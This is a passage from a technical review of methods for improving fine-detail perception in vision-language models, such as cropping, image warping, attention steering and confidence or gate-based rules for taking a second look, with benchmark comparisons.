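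FOCUS raised the newer LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on V\* from 74.5% to 92.1%. It also used much less compute than ZoomEye, which searches smaller and smaller pieces of the image and runs the model three times on each. On the perception questions of MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader benchmark, the same model scored 52.0% without cropping, 54.2% with FOCUS and 56.3% with ZoomEye. FOCUS ran the model an average of about 8 times per question, and ZoomEye 42 times. But FOCUS lowered accuracy on satellite and aerial images from 52.0% to 46.7%, and on diagrams and tables from 65% to 58%.

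Zhong and colleagues point out that the method also depends on the resolution of its map. With LLaVA-1.5, each cell of the map is about 320 pixels wide in an image about 7,700 pixels wide. If the object never appears among the candidates, extra checks won't find it.

### Keeping the surroundings

A tight crop can show a number clearly but leave out the column heading needed to interpret it. The heading is still in the full picture, but the model has to connect the sharp crop with a blurry overview. *Visual Funnel* (Jung, Go and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting errors "contextual blindness". In one example, a model given only a tight crop mistakes a parking space for a traffic lane.

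Visual Funnel supplies three crops of increasing size. To get its attention map, it asks the model where in the image it should look to answer the question. The smallest crop is a square with side *S*, the model's input resolution. The sizes of the others depend on *h*, the entropy of the attention map on a scale from 0 (all on one patch) to 1 (evenly spread):

$$\alpha_1 = 1.2 + 0.6h, \qquad \alpha_2 = 1.6 + 1.2h$$

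If *S* is 336 pixels and *h* is 0.5, the three crops are 336, 504 and 739 pixels wide. More diffuse attention leads to wider crops. The program resizes all three to *S* and adds them to the original image.

The method centres the smallest crop on the attention-weighted average position over the whole image. For each wider crop, it recalculates the centre using only the attention around the previous centre. An average position works poorly when attention has two peaks. If half the attention falls on a sign at the left edge and half on a door at the right, the average lies in the middle, where there may be nothing relevant. Jung and colleagues say that the method is meant for questions with one region of interest.

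For a fair test, the method was compared with a version of ViCrop that adds the three best separate regions from ViCrop's attention map. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. InfoVQA asks about infographics, and the token counts and times are averages on DocVQA.

| Input | DocVQA | InfoVQA | Tokens | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 51.5 | 34.2 | 1,200 | 450 |
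| ViCrop, one crop | 54.2 | 39.4 | 1,800 | 780 |
| ViCrop, three crops | 55.3 | 39.9 | 2,400 | 920 |
| Visual Funnel | 61.1 | 49.6 | 2,300 | 890 |

Nested crops raised the score far more than separate crops did, with nearly the same number of tokens. The entropy formula accounts for only a small part of this gain, since crops of fixed sizes still reached 59.5% on DocVQA. The special prompt also helped little without the extra crops (55.1%). A fourth, even wider crop lowered the score slightly.

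It is less clear how much of this gain would carry over to a stronger setup. Gröpl and colleagues measured a DocVQA score of 90.8 for the larger 7B version of the same model before adding any crops. They used a different scoring rule, but a score that high still leaves much less room for improvement.

### Stretching the picture

*Constructive Distortion* (Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the surroundings, by distorting the image instead of cropping it. Its method, AttWarp, stretches the parts of the image that get the most attention and squeezes the rest. The model gets the distorted image in place of the original, so the final pass has no extra image tokens.

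The program handles the two directions separately. To work out the new widths, it adds up the attention *A* in each column and computes a running total, as a share of the whole:

$$M_x(j) = \frac{\sum_{k \le j} m_x(k)}{\sum_k m_x(k)}, \qquad m_x(k) = \sum_i A_{ik}$$

The program fills the point halfway across the new picture from the column where the running total of attention reaches one half, and it fills every other point the same way. Each column therefore gets a share of the width equal to its share of the attention. For example, if an image 400 pixels wide has four columns of equal width that receive 10%, 60%, 20% and 10% of the attention, their new widths are 40, 240, 80 and 40 pixels. The program does the same with the rows.

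The warp keeps objects in order from left to right and from top to bottom, so the sign is still left of the door. It can enlarge several regions at once. In images with two to five marked targets, 89% of the targets became larger. A column squeezed from 100 pixels to 40 has to lose fine detail, so Dalal and colleagues' claim that the warp preserves all the information in the image is true only of the layout.

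The program can also repeat the warp. It reads a new attention map from the distorted picture, warps the picture again, and stops when two successive maps are nearly the same. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL, in per cent.

| Method | TextVQA | GQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 81.0 | 62.4 | 77.3 |
| ViCrop | 83.8 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| AttWarp, once | 84.7 | 64.0 | 84.1 |
| AttWarp, repeated | 85.9 | 64.8 | 85.3 |

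ViCrop scored lower than AttWarp even though it gives the model more image tokens. The difference is clearest on GQA, which has many questions about how objects relate to each other. ViCrop did worse there than using no crop.

Stretching may also tolerate misplaced attention better than cropping. On TextVQA, the most strongly attended point fell inside the annotated box 37% of the time before warping and 42% after. A tight crop around the wrong point loses the evidence, which a stretched picture still contains at a reduced size. In a sample of 150 questions, AttWarp cut LLaVA's errors from 61 to 42, and those involving very small details from 12 to 3. Dalal and colleagues found that it still failed when the attention was on the wrong object.

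### Removing the space between objects

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that irrelevant background causes more errors than small object size does. Their method therefore crops the relevant objects and closes up the space between them while preserving their layout.

HiDe makes a separate attention map for each key word in the question, which helps when the question names two objects. It smooths each map and removes attention sinks by subtracting a background map, obtained from irrelevant words in a generic search prompt. It then draws boxes around the areas above a threshold. HiDe extends the edges of the boxes into lines across the whole image, which divide it into horizontal and vertical strips, and deletes every strip that contains no part of a box. If a dog occupies columns 200 to 400 of a photo and a bicycle occupies columns 3,000 to 3,400, the new image is 600 pixels wide,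 with the dog still to the left of the bicycle. The model receives the new image together with the original.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested whether the layout matters by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same regions either one after another or with their relative positions kept. The model scored 94.8% on V\*'s questions about attributes with both versions. On the questions about spatial relations, it scored 76.3% without help, 73.7% with the crops in sequence and 88.2% with the layout kept.

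They also ran ViCrop on the same models. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the two parts of V\*.

| Model | Questions | Original | ViCrop | HiDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attributes | 80.9 | 89.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Spatial | 76.3 | 71.1 | 88.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | Attributes | 81.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | Spatial | 78.9 | 75.0 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Attributes | 87.0 | 89.6 | 92.9 |
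| Qwen3-VL-8B | Spatial | 78.9 | 75.0 | 85.5 |

ViCrop improved results on attribute questions but worsened them on spatial-relation questions for all three models. There are only 76 spatial questions, so each drop amounts to three or four answers, but a drop would be expected from a method that crops a single box. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViCrop's box covered an average of 47% of the target area on spatial questions, compared with 89% for HiDe's boxes.

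HiDe's V\* scores may be somewhat inflated because Liu, Hu and colleagues chose its settings using V\*. HR-Bench is the better test because they kept those same settings for it. On HR-Bench's 8K images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 73.1% alone, 75.6% with ViCrop and 83.9% with HiDe.

FlashAttention doesn't output attention weights, so HiDe runs it first and then recomputes the weights for only the few words it needs. This cut peak memory from over 96 GB to about 20 GB. Answering all the V\* questions took Qwen2.5-VL-7B about 7 minutes on its own, 14 with HiDe, and 28 with a version of ViCrop that used equally little memory.

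HiDe doesn't always score highest. When Wu, Yu and Latecki retested these methods on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 576 tokens for the original image, ViCrop averaged 66.8% over three benchmarks and HiDe averaged 61.5%, but at native resolution HiDe scored 91.6% on V\* and ViCrop scored 78.0%. ViCrop's 66.8% depended on tuning its layer and crop size for each benchmark. With its published settings it averaged 54.7%, only one point better than no crop, so anyone implementing it on a new model will probably need to adjust both.

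## What a second look adds

A crop can bring back detail that the first pass lost, and it spreads the same object over more image tokens. It also removes the surroundings and gives the object a larger share of the model's attention. Premise 2 requires only that some of these changes supply what the first pass lacked, but a designer needs to know which ones. The system has to go back to the original file if detail is missing, but adjusting the model's attention might be enough, without a crop, if the model only gave the evidence too little weight.

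### Cropping by hand

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of answer size with their crops around annotated answers, which don't depend on the model's own attention. They sorted the 4,370 TextVQA questions, each with its answer in only one place, by how much of the image the answer's box covers: less than 0.5% (773 questions), 0.5% to 5% (2,411), and 5% or more (1,186). For each question, they cut out the smallest square around the box, resized it to the model's input resolution and gave it to the model along with the original image. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the crop.

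| Model | Small answer region | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.13 → 55.76 | 19.57 → 52.02 | 36.32 → 45.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.38 → 69.95 | 47.74 → 65.36 | 50.65 → 56.96 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.42 → 70.35 | 65.09 → 75.49 | 68.60 → 71.05 |
| GPT-4o | 65.76 → 75.63 | 72.81 → 81.32 | 69.17 → 71.72 |

All of these models are old by now, but in each one the crop helped more as the text got smaller. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. A result from LLaVA-NeXT, which takes in more detail than LLaVA-1.5, is consistent with this. ViCrop with relative attention raised LLaVA-NeXT's V\* score by only 3.7 points, compared with 19.9 for LLaVA-1.5.

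Size wasn't the only obstacle, though. With the crop, LLaVA-1.5 did better on small text (70%) than on large text (57%). If size had been the only problem, cropping should have brought small text only level with large text. Questions about large text may be harder for other reasons. But a tight square around a small answer also narrows down which of the many words in the photo to read, and a square around a large answer narrows this down much less.

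### Enlarging without cropping, hiding without enlarging

Liu and colleagues, who built HiDe, tried to separate these effects on V\* with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Enlarging the whole image did not reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it on questions about several objects. When they kept the image at its normal size and hid more and more of the background, accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas this left raised it further, and adding blank space lowered it.

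They take this to mean that cropping works by removing background and that magnification contributes little. The hiding experiments are good evidence that background does harm, although a mask that covers everything except the target also shows the model where the target is. The evidence against magnification is weaker. Enlarging a whole photo increases the image tokens for the sign and the background in the same proportion, so enlarging only the sign might still help.

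### Showing the same pixels again

InCue, by Wu, Yu and Latecki, begins by testing the explanation that a second look helps by adding detail. They cropped the annotated region once from the original photo and once from the reduced image the model had already received. They encoded both crops at the same resolution, so the only difference was that one contained real detail and the other interpolated pixels. On V\* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both crops helped a lot, and the one from the original was only 0.5 points better.

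The difference is one question in 191, and it is a net figure, so the two crops may have fixed partly different questions. But the finding also held elsewhere. Over 32 combinations of model, benchmark, input size and region, the crop from the reduced image gained a median of 9 points, and a median of 85% of the original crop's gain. A crop of the same size from a different part of the image added at most 1.6 points on V\*.

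Wu, Yu and Latecki next removed the encoding step as well. They appended copies of the image tokens that the model had already computed for the region to the input. The copies add no new information, but they increase the region's share of the attention. Suppose the sign's tokens get 2% of the attention. Three extra copies make their weight before normalisation four times as large, so their share rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.98), or about 7.5%. Adding log 4 to the sign's attention scores before the softmax has the same effect without any copies.

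Copying raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 12.1 points on questions from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photos. Copying the same number of tokens from the whole image raised it by 2.3 points. The effect was much smaller on V\*. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V\* in per cent and the change in points from each intervention.

| Image tokens, at most | Accuracy | Copy the region's tokens | Copy tokens from the whole image | Raise attention to the region |
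|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 62.8 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.6 |
| 1,024 | 70.7 | +4.7 | +1.6 | +6.3 |
| 2,048 | 68.6 | +4.2 | +1.0 | +5.8 |
| 16,384 | 79.1 | +3.7 | −1.0 | +4.2 |

Extra weight helps by itself, and boosting attention directly works better than copying. But extra weight usually helps less than encoding the region again, even from the same blurry pixels. A third possible explanation, then, is that the encoder received enough pixels to answer the question but compressed them into too few tokens.

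### Steering attention instead of cropping

InCue turns the finding about weight into a method that adds no image tokens. It needs a target for the attention, and builds one from two signals. *A* is the attention that each image token gets from the text after the image, averaged over a block of later layers (15 to 26 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). *S* is the sensitivity used in Entropy-Gradient Grounding, the size of the gradient of the answer's entropy at each image token. The program multiplies them and rescales the result to add up to one:

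$$J_i = \frac{A_i S_i}{\sum_j A_j S_j}$$

If a sign has attention of 0.2 and sensitivity of 0.6, a door has 0.3 and 0.3, and an irrelevant corner has 0.5 and 0.1, their values of *J* are about 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19. The corner ranks last despite having the most attention, because changing it would hardly affect the answer.

The program then slides a window half as wide and half as high as the image over *J*, finds the position with the largest total, and multiplies the values inside by four. After rescaling, this is the target *T*. To move the attention towards it, the program adds an offset Δ*U* to the image tokens and adjusts that offset by gradient descent on

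$$L = -\log \lVert A \odot T \rVert_2$$

The loss falls when more attention goes where the target is high. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The program recomputes the attention, sensitivity and target after each step, and reads out the answer after six steps.

With the best settings for each benchmark, InCue raised InternVL3-8B from 70.7% to 79.6% on V\*, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at native resolution from 79.1% to 82.7%. With one fixed setting per model, the scores were 77.5% and 81.7%, and the average gain over all the tests was about two points, which is modest for the time it takes. On V\* at native resolution, the researchers' code took 52.5 seconds per question instead of 6.2, even though it ran the optimisation only on the third of questions where the model was least certain.

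The corrected answers seem to depend on the visual evidence. When Wu, Yu and Latecki blanked out the few tokens covering the target after the last step, accuracy at 576 tokens dropped from 64.4% to 37.7%. Blanking out the same number of tokens elsewhere changed nothing. Directly minimising entropy to make the model more certain changed at most two of the 191 answers.

They also describe three kinds of failure. Sometimes the target is so small that its tokens no longer contain the necessary detail, so extra attention to them doesn't help. Sometimes the model relies on its expectations and calls a fire hydrant red or a tablecloth white whatever the picture shows. Sometimes the model starts out confident in a wrong answer, and the right option becomes more likely at each step but never overtakes it.

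### How hard it is to find the region

Wu, Yu and Latecki conclude that finding the region is the easy part, because a random readout of the model's output selects regions about as well as entropy does.

Their tests of ViCrop suggest that this depends on how precise the crop has to be. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a base crop size of 448 pixels, ViCrop's crop contained the target on 19% of V\* questions with the default layer, 17, and on 63% with the best one, 19. *J* reached 65%. With a window half the image's width and height, *J* succeeded on 83% of questions, but a window that large contains the target 28% of the time by chance. With a window an eighth of the image's width and height, *J* succeeded on 53%.

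### Sorting failures by what fixes them

The comparisons so far all use average accuracy, which can hide a mixture of causes. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) examined failures individually. They collected 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly but then answered correctly when given a crop of the annotated region. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B on questions from V\*, TextVQA and ZoomBench. Wei, He and colleagues (2026) introduced ZoomBench, a set of 845 questions about small details, in *Zooming without Zooming*. Ge and colleagues varied the photo's resolution in the first pass, from a seventeenth of its pixels up to native resolution, and reconstructed the exact image that each encoder received.

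They then tried cheaper second looks on each failure and assigned it to the cheapest kind that worked:

1. **Reuse.** The model gets the region's existing tokens again, or gets only those tokens.
2. **Isolation.** The program blanks out the background, or encodes the region again at the size the model already saw.
3. **Enlargement.** The program crops the region from the reduced image and enlarges it, so the same pixels fill more tokens.
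4. **New pixels.** Only a crop from the original file works.

A fix counted only if the model gave the right answer and assigned it a higher probability than all the alternatives combined. Each second look also had a sham version, the same operation on a random region of equal size, and a fix didn't count if the sham achieved it too. The shams were necessary because blanking out everything except a random region "fixed" 9% to 15% of the failures on V\* and ZoomBench, compared with 23% to 38% for the right region. The gap was much larger for enlargement, at 65% to 74% for the right region and 1% to 2% for the sham.

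Here are the shares for Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the three models, in per cent of the failures that a crop fixed.

| Questions | Pixels kept in the first pass | Reuse | Isolation | Enlargement | New pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | about 1/18 | 11 | 29 | 43 | 17 |
| V\* | 1/4 | 21 | 44 | 27 | 8 |
| ZoomBench | about 1/18 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 43 |
| ZoomBench | 1/4 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 21 |
| TextVQA | about 1/17 | 4 | 10 | 38 | 48 |
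| TextVQA | 1/4 | 11 | 23 | 45 | 22 |

Even when the images had been severely shrunk, at least half of these failures could be corrected without new pixels. In one V\* photo, the purple of a bag was visible in the reduced image, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified the colour correctly only when the same pixels filled more tokens. In another photo, by contrast, the model misidentified a spider on a sail as a bird until it received the original pixels.

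The shares show which fix was sufficient, and they depend on the order of the list. A failure that both isolation and enlargement would fix is counted under isolation. Enlargement also adds weight as well as finer tokens. In the most reduced V\* images, a typical target filled four tokens in Qwen2.5-VL's first pass and got 256 more from the enlarged crop, while the reuse test added back only the original four. InCue's copying test is the better control because it matched the number of tokens in the crop, and it gained only 1.0 to 4.7 points on V\*. Extra weight therefore probably explains a small part of enlargement's effect.

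Answers to questions about objects kept improving up to a surprisingly large enlargement, 6 to 12 times the region's first-pass width and height, which means 36 to 144 times as many tokens. Answers to questions about text stopped improving at about 4 times and then got worse. Interpolation also helped crops taken from the original file. In the most reduced V\* and ZoomBench images, the original resolution is about 4 times the first-pass size, yet stretching the crop to 8 times fixed another 8% to 27% of the failures. If success at any degree of enlargement counts, 68% to 94% of failures at the coarsest setting needed no new pixels. That range is somewhat generous, because each failure gets up to eleven attempts.

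### Why the studies disagree

How far the first pass shrank the photo explains much of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues estimate that each time the number of pixels halves, the odds that a failure needs new pixels rise by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. Once they accounted for the shrinking, the size of the target made little difference to those odds on V\* and ZoomBench. They also looked at 304 cases in which a crop fixed the same model's answer to the same question at both 1/17 and 1/4 of the pixels. The share that needed new pixels was 45% at 1/17 and 16% at 1/4.

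InCue's main tests are in the middle of this range. An average V\* photo has about 3.6 million pixels, and Qwen2.5-VL can hold roughly an eighth to a half of them in 576 to 2,048 tokens. Ge and colleagues found that when the model's tokens could hold a quarter of the pixels, 79% of its fixable V\* failures needed no new pixels, which is close to InCue's median of 85%.

HiDe's explanation does best at native resolution, where a crop can't add any pixels. Isolation alone fixed most of the V\* failures there. Cropping still raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\* from 79.1% to 93.7%. InCue started from the same 79.1% but gained only 3.7 points when Wu, Yu and Latecki gave it the annotated box as a perfect target. By that comparison, steering attention provides about a quarter of the benefit of a well-placed crop, and the rest comes from encoding the region separately. A better steering method might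 provide more.

Text behaves differently. TextVQA's photos have only about a million pixels, and at native resolution a crop left Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at 75%, because it spoiled about as many answers as it corrected. When Ge and colleagues shrank the same photos to about a seventeenth of their pixels, 27% to 35% of the fixable failures still needed the original pixels, however much the researchers enlarged the shrunken photos. Letters become unreadable at a level of blur that still leaves a bag's colour visible. This fits the large gains on small text that Zhang and colleagues found with LLaVA-1.5, which shrinks every photo to 336 pixels.

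Ge and colleagues still disagree with InCue about whether finding the right region is the bigger obstacle. They used annotated regions for all these results. When they had the models write the coordinates themselves from the most reduced images, the boxes covered the centre of the target on only 19% to 62% of questions. With those boxes, 33% to 78% of the failures that a correct crop would have fixed were not fixed by any kind of second look. They conclude that finding the region is the bigger obstacle when the first pass is coarse. But InCue's task was much easier than writing tight boxes from a thumbnail, because it read internal signals from at least 576 tokens and could succeed with a window covering a quarter of the image.

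### Training the benefit into a single pass

If a crop often adds no information, a model could in principle learn to answer without it. Wei and colleagues tried this with region-to-image distillation, which uses crops to produce training data and then trains the model to answer from the whole image.

Wei and colleagues used a segmentation program to find and crop objects that covered less than a tenth of a photo. Large "teacher" models received only the crop and wrote questions about its details, such as tiny lettering or the number of small items. The teachers answered each question several times, and the researchers kept only questions whose answers largely agreed. A question like "What colour is the handle?" can be clear for the crop but ambiguous for the whole photo, so they drew a box around the region in the full image and referred to the box in the question. After removing questions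 that a small model answered easily, they trained three Qwen models on the remaining 74,000 by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. At test time, the models receive the full image without a box or crop.

Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 86.4% to 91.1% on V\* and from 74.6% to 82.0% on HR-Bench's 8K images. The untrained model with a zoom tool scored 90.1% and 78.0%. The trained model was also about ten times as fast as systems that zoom.

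To see what had changed, Wei and colleagues measured the "zooming gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on the crop alone and its accuracy on the full image. The figures are percentages on ZoomBench.

| Model | Full image | Crop alone | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9 | 63.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 58.1 | 73.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.2 | 70.1 | 22.8 |
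| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3 | 78.3 | 19.1 |

Training raised accuracy on the full image by 20 points and accuracy on the crop by 10. About half of the full-image gain therefore looks like better recognition in general, and the other half like learning to manage without the crop. The method's ZoomBench scores are probably also inflated, because Wei and colleagues built the benchmark with the same procedure as the training data, though people checked the questions.

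They also report that the trained models direct more of their relative attention to the evidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share inside the annotated box rose from 17.4% to 21.6%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose only from 12.4% to 13.4%, while the model's ZoomBench score rose by 13 points. Better-placed attention is very unlikely to explain all of that gain.

In a smaller comparison with 10,000 training questions, having the teachers write their questions from crops instead of the full image raised the method's average over six benchmarks from 66.9% to 70.9%. Leaving out the drawn boxes lowered it from 70.9% to 68.0%, so marking the region during training helped the model even on tests without marks.

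Wei and colleagues argue that a system should save its tools for actions whose results the model can't predict, such as a web search, and learn the rest. They made two models trained to zoom answer without their tools, and average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 2.0 points for DeepEyes and 0.6 for Thyme. But the remaining gap of 15 points on ZoomBench means that even their own model would often benefit from a crop. They also trained on full-resolution images, and they accept that zooming adds information when the system has shrunk the photo first.

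## When another look is worth taking

A second look can spoil a right answer as well as correct a wrong one, so its value depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of wrong answers that a look fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)f - pb$$

Suppose another look corrects 25% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, it gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. At 90%, it gains only 2.5 points and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls by 2 points. Another look raises accuracy only if the model starts below *f*/(*f* + *b*), where *f* is the fraction of wrong answers corrected and *b* is the fraction of right answers made wrong. At these rates, the threshold is about 83%.

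A crop can break a correct answer even when it is in the right place. When Ge and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B crops of the annotated regions in full-resolution TextVQA photos, the crops fixed about as many answers as they broke. This may be because a crop can cut away the context that identified the target, a problem that Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaGround*. They study computer screenshots, where a model has to click the element that an instruction describes. Training a model to use a zoom tool may also improve the answers it gives without the tool, so that effect has to be counted too. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates it from the effect of using the tool.

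A rule that sent only wrong answers back for another look would keep every fix and never turn a right answer wrong. Premise 3 assumes that a rule based on the model's own signals can come close to this.

### Looking only when the model is unsure

The simplest signal is the model's confidence in its first answer, which some systems also use to decide when to retrieve documents. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, average the probabilities of the *T* tokens in the answer:

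$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t)$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 has a score *C* of 0.7. If *C* reaches a threshold, the program keeps the answer. Otherwise, it has the model name the question's object, asks the model where that object is, and reads the attention from the object's name to the image. It then slides windows over the resulting attention map to choose a crop, much as ViCrop does. If the question names two objects, the crop covers both.

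The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A-OKVQA has questions about photos that also require general knowledge.

| Questions | Rule | Accuracy (%) | Questions cropped (%) | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Never crop | 71.4 | 0 | not given |
| A-OKVQA | Always crop | 72.0 | 100 | 26 |
| A-OKVQA | Crop when unsure | 73.1 | 32 | 13 |
| V\* | Never crop | 75.9 | 0 | not given |
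| V\* | Always crop | 85.9 | 100 | 64 |
| V\* | Crop when unsure | 86.4 | 77 | 78 |

On A-OKVQA, the selective rule scored higher than always cropping, so the crops it skipped would have turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. In an example from Shen and colleagues, the model correctly answered "speeding" when asked what is prohibited when driving on a street, but changed its answer to "slow down" after seeing a crop of a sign reading "SLOW DOWN!"

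However, this advantage depends on a threshold of 0.734, the best of several that Shen and colleagues compared on the same benchmark. With a threshold of 0.96 for every benchmark, A-OKVQA accuracy was 72.2%, hardly better than with constant cropping, and the rule skipped only a tenth of the crops.

On V\*, the selective rule answered one more of the 191 questions correctly than constant cropping did, but it took longer. The program has to answer every question once before it can measure confidence, and it then cropped the image for most of them. The choice of region affected accuracy far more. Constant cropping with ordinary attention maps left accuracy at 75.9%, and LookWise's maps raised it to 85.9%.

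### A gate that predicts whether detail will help

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Zoom*, train a small network, called a gate, to predict whether more detail would help, instead of using the model's confidence in the answer it already has. They ran a model on the same questions at increasing resolutions and kept the questions it got wrong at low resolution and right at higher ones. For each question, they picked one of the resolutions at random and trained the gate to trigger another look if the model had been wrong at that resolution, and to let the model answer if it had been right.

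Q-Zoom's gate starts as a copy of three of the model's layers and branches off after layer 18. It reads the vector of the question's last token and outputs a probability that the model needs more detail. It does this before the model writes anything, so Q-Zoom doesn't need to produce a first answer, as LookWise does.

If the gate triggers another look, a second branch predicts which region to look at. Shi and colleagues trained this branch on the model's own attention maps, after removing attention sinks. They labeled patches with at least a fifth of the highest attention as evidence, and patches well below that level and outside the evidence box as background. They left uncertain patches out of the training. The system averaged 78.1% over seven benchmarks when trained on 50,000 of these automatic labels, and 78.0% when trained on 68,000 human-drawn boxes.

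They also fine-tuned the model on about 7,000 questions that the original model got right and the version with a crop got wrong. This lowers the break rate directly. The table shows accuracy in per cent with at most 576 tokens for the original image. Speeds in brackets are relative to the same model without crops.

| Model | Benchmarks | No crop | Always crop | Crop when the gate calls for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
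| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Documents and text | 81.8 | 86.1 (0.63) | 85.6 (0.81) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | High-resolution photos | 52.5 | 67.3 (0.52) | 66.6 (0.54) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Documents and text | 81.1 | 84.3 (0.63) | 84.3 (0.82) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | High-resolution photos | 55.3 | 70.2 (0.55) | 68.8 (0.61) |

The gate saves time on documents with little or no loss of accuracy. On high-resolution photos it saves little time, because most questions need the crop. It never raises accuracy, whereas LookWise's rule did on A-OKVQA. Fine-tuning may be the reason, since it leaves fewer harmful crops to skip. For Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuning added 1.4 points on documents and 3.1 on photos. The gate's training data also had no examples of harmful looks, because Shi and colleagues discarded questions that the model got right at low resolution and wrong at a higher one.

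The savings are larger when the alternative is to feed in the whole image at up to 4,096 tokens. Compared with that, Q-Zoom made Qwen2.5-VL-7B 2.5 times as fast on documents, with 53% fewer image tokens, and 4.4 times as fast on high-resolution photos, with 73% fewer. It also raised accuracy on the photos from 64.2% to 66.7%.

### Errors the model is sure of

A model that looks again only when its confidence is low will miss every confident error. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong and the model is confident in 15 of those. Even if another look fixed every wrong answer it was used on, it could correct only 25. Many of the missed errors may come from looking in the wrong place, because a model looking at the neighbour's door can still read a house number clearly. Another look can also fail to help when confidence is low, because a crop can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

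Shen and colleagues support their trigger with the finding that crops tended to raise a model's confidence when it started low. This doesn't show that the crops improved the answers, because a crop can also make a model surer of a wrong answer. Low scores also have more room to rise, whatever the crop shows.

Chen and colleagues used their replayed searches to test the decision whether to look again. Most of the extra looks were not worth taking, while stopping was safe at 918 of the 979 points where the model had chosen to stop. They then had other models make the choice. Several were near 50% balanced accuracy, which is chance level, even though they answered the underlying questions well. Some trained search agents instead stopped when another look would have helped. Chen and colleagues argue that confidence can't determine whether another look is worth taking, because it measures the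 model's current belief and not the effect of evidence the model hasn't seen.

The size of the target can also trigger another look. In AdaGround, the model draws a box around the element it intends to click, and the program zooms in if the box is too small. Qwen3-VL turns each square of 32 × 32 pixels into one token, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rises steeply until the target is about three tokens wide, then much more slowly. An icon 24 pixels wide spans only 0.75 of a token, so the program enlarges it fourfold. Checking size triggers another look at tiny targets even when the model is confident, although the model may have drawn its box around the wrong icon.

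AdaGround also checks the result of each look. It draws a red circle at the proposed click, enlarges the area around it, and asks the model whether the circle is on the right element. The new click replaces the old one only if the model gives it at least as high a probability of "yes". AdaGround uses the same check to choose between two ways of zooming, which were right on 59.6% and 63.5% of tasks with Qwen3-VL-8B. At least one was right on 68.9%, so a perfect check would gain 5.4 points over the better method alone.

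### Choosing the next look as an experiment

A system that decides to look again still has to choose a region. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, treat each possible crop as an experiment and prefer the one with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid d)}\left[H(\theta \mid z, d)\right]$$

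Here *d* is a candidate crop, *θ* stands for the unknowns (the target's location and the answer), and *z* is what the crop might show. The first term is the current uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty left after the look. If a shop is equally likely to open at 8 or 9, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. A crop that has a 60% chance of showing the sign clearly, and otherwise shows nothing useful, leaves 0.4 bits on average, so its expected gain is 0.6 bits.

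Calculating this for every possible crop would take far too much computation. Liu and colleagues therefore reduce it to a product of two probabilities:

$$J(d) = \left(\int_{x \in d} p(x)\,dx\right)\phi(d)$$

The integral is the probability that the target lies inside the crop, and *φ*(*d*) is the probability that the crop is sharp enough to show it. The table uses invented numbers for a sign on a shop front.

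| View | Contains the sign | Sharp enough to read | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Right half | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Shop front | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Door only | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The shop front is the best next look. The whole photo is too blurry, and the door alone will probably miss the sign.

Models often answer incorrectly even when they can see the target clearly, contrary to what the shortcut assumes. In one example, a good crop shows four orange structures and the model confidently counts three. This look was a success under the formula because it removed the model's uncertainty.

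Their program, FOVEA, uses a rougher version of the idea. When a model asks for a crop, FOVEA also tries one scaled by 0.8 and another by 1.5. For each of the three crops, it asks the model three times whether the crop has enough information to answer the question, then uses the crop with the most yes answers. Over five benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 73.3% without crops, 75.1% as an agent using its own crops, and 77.7% with FOVEA.

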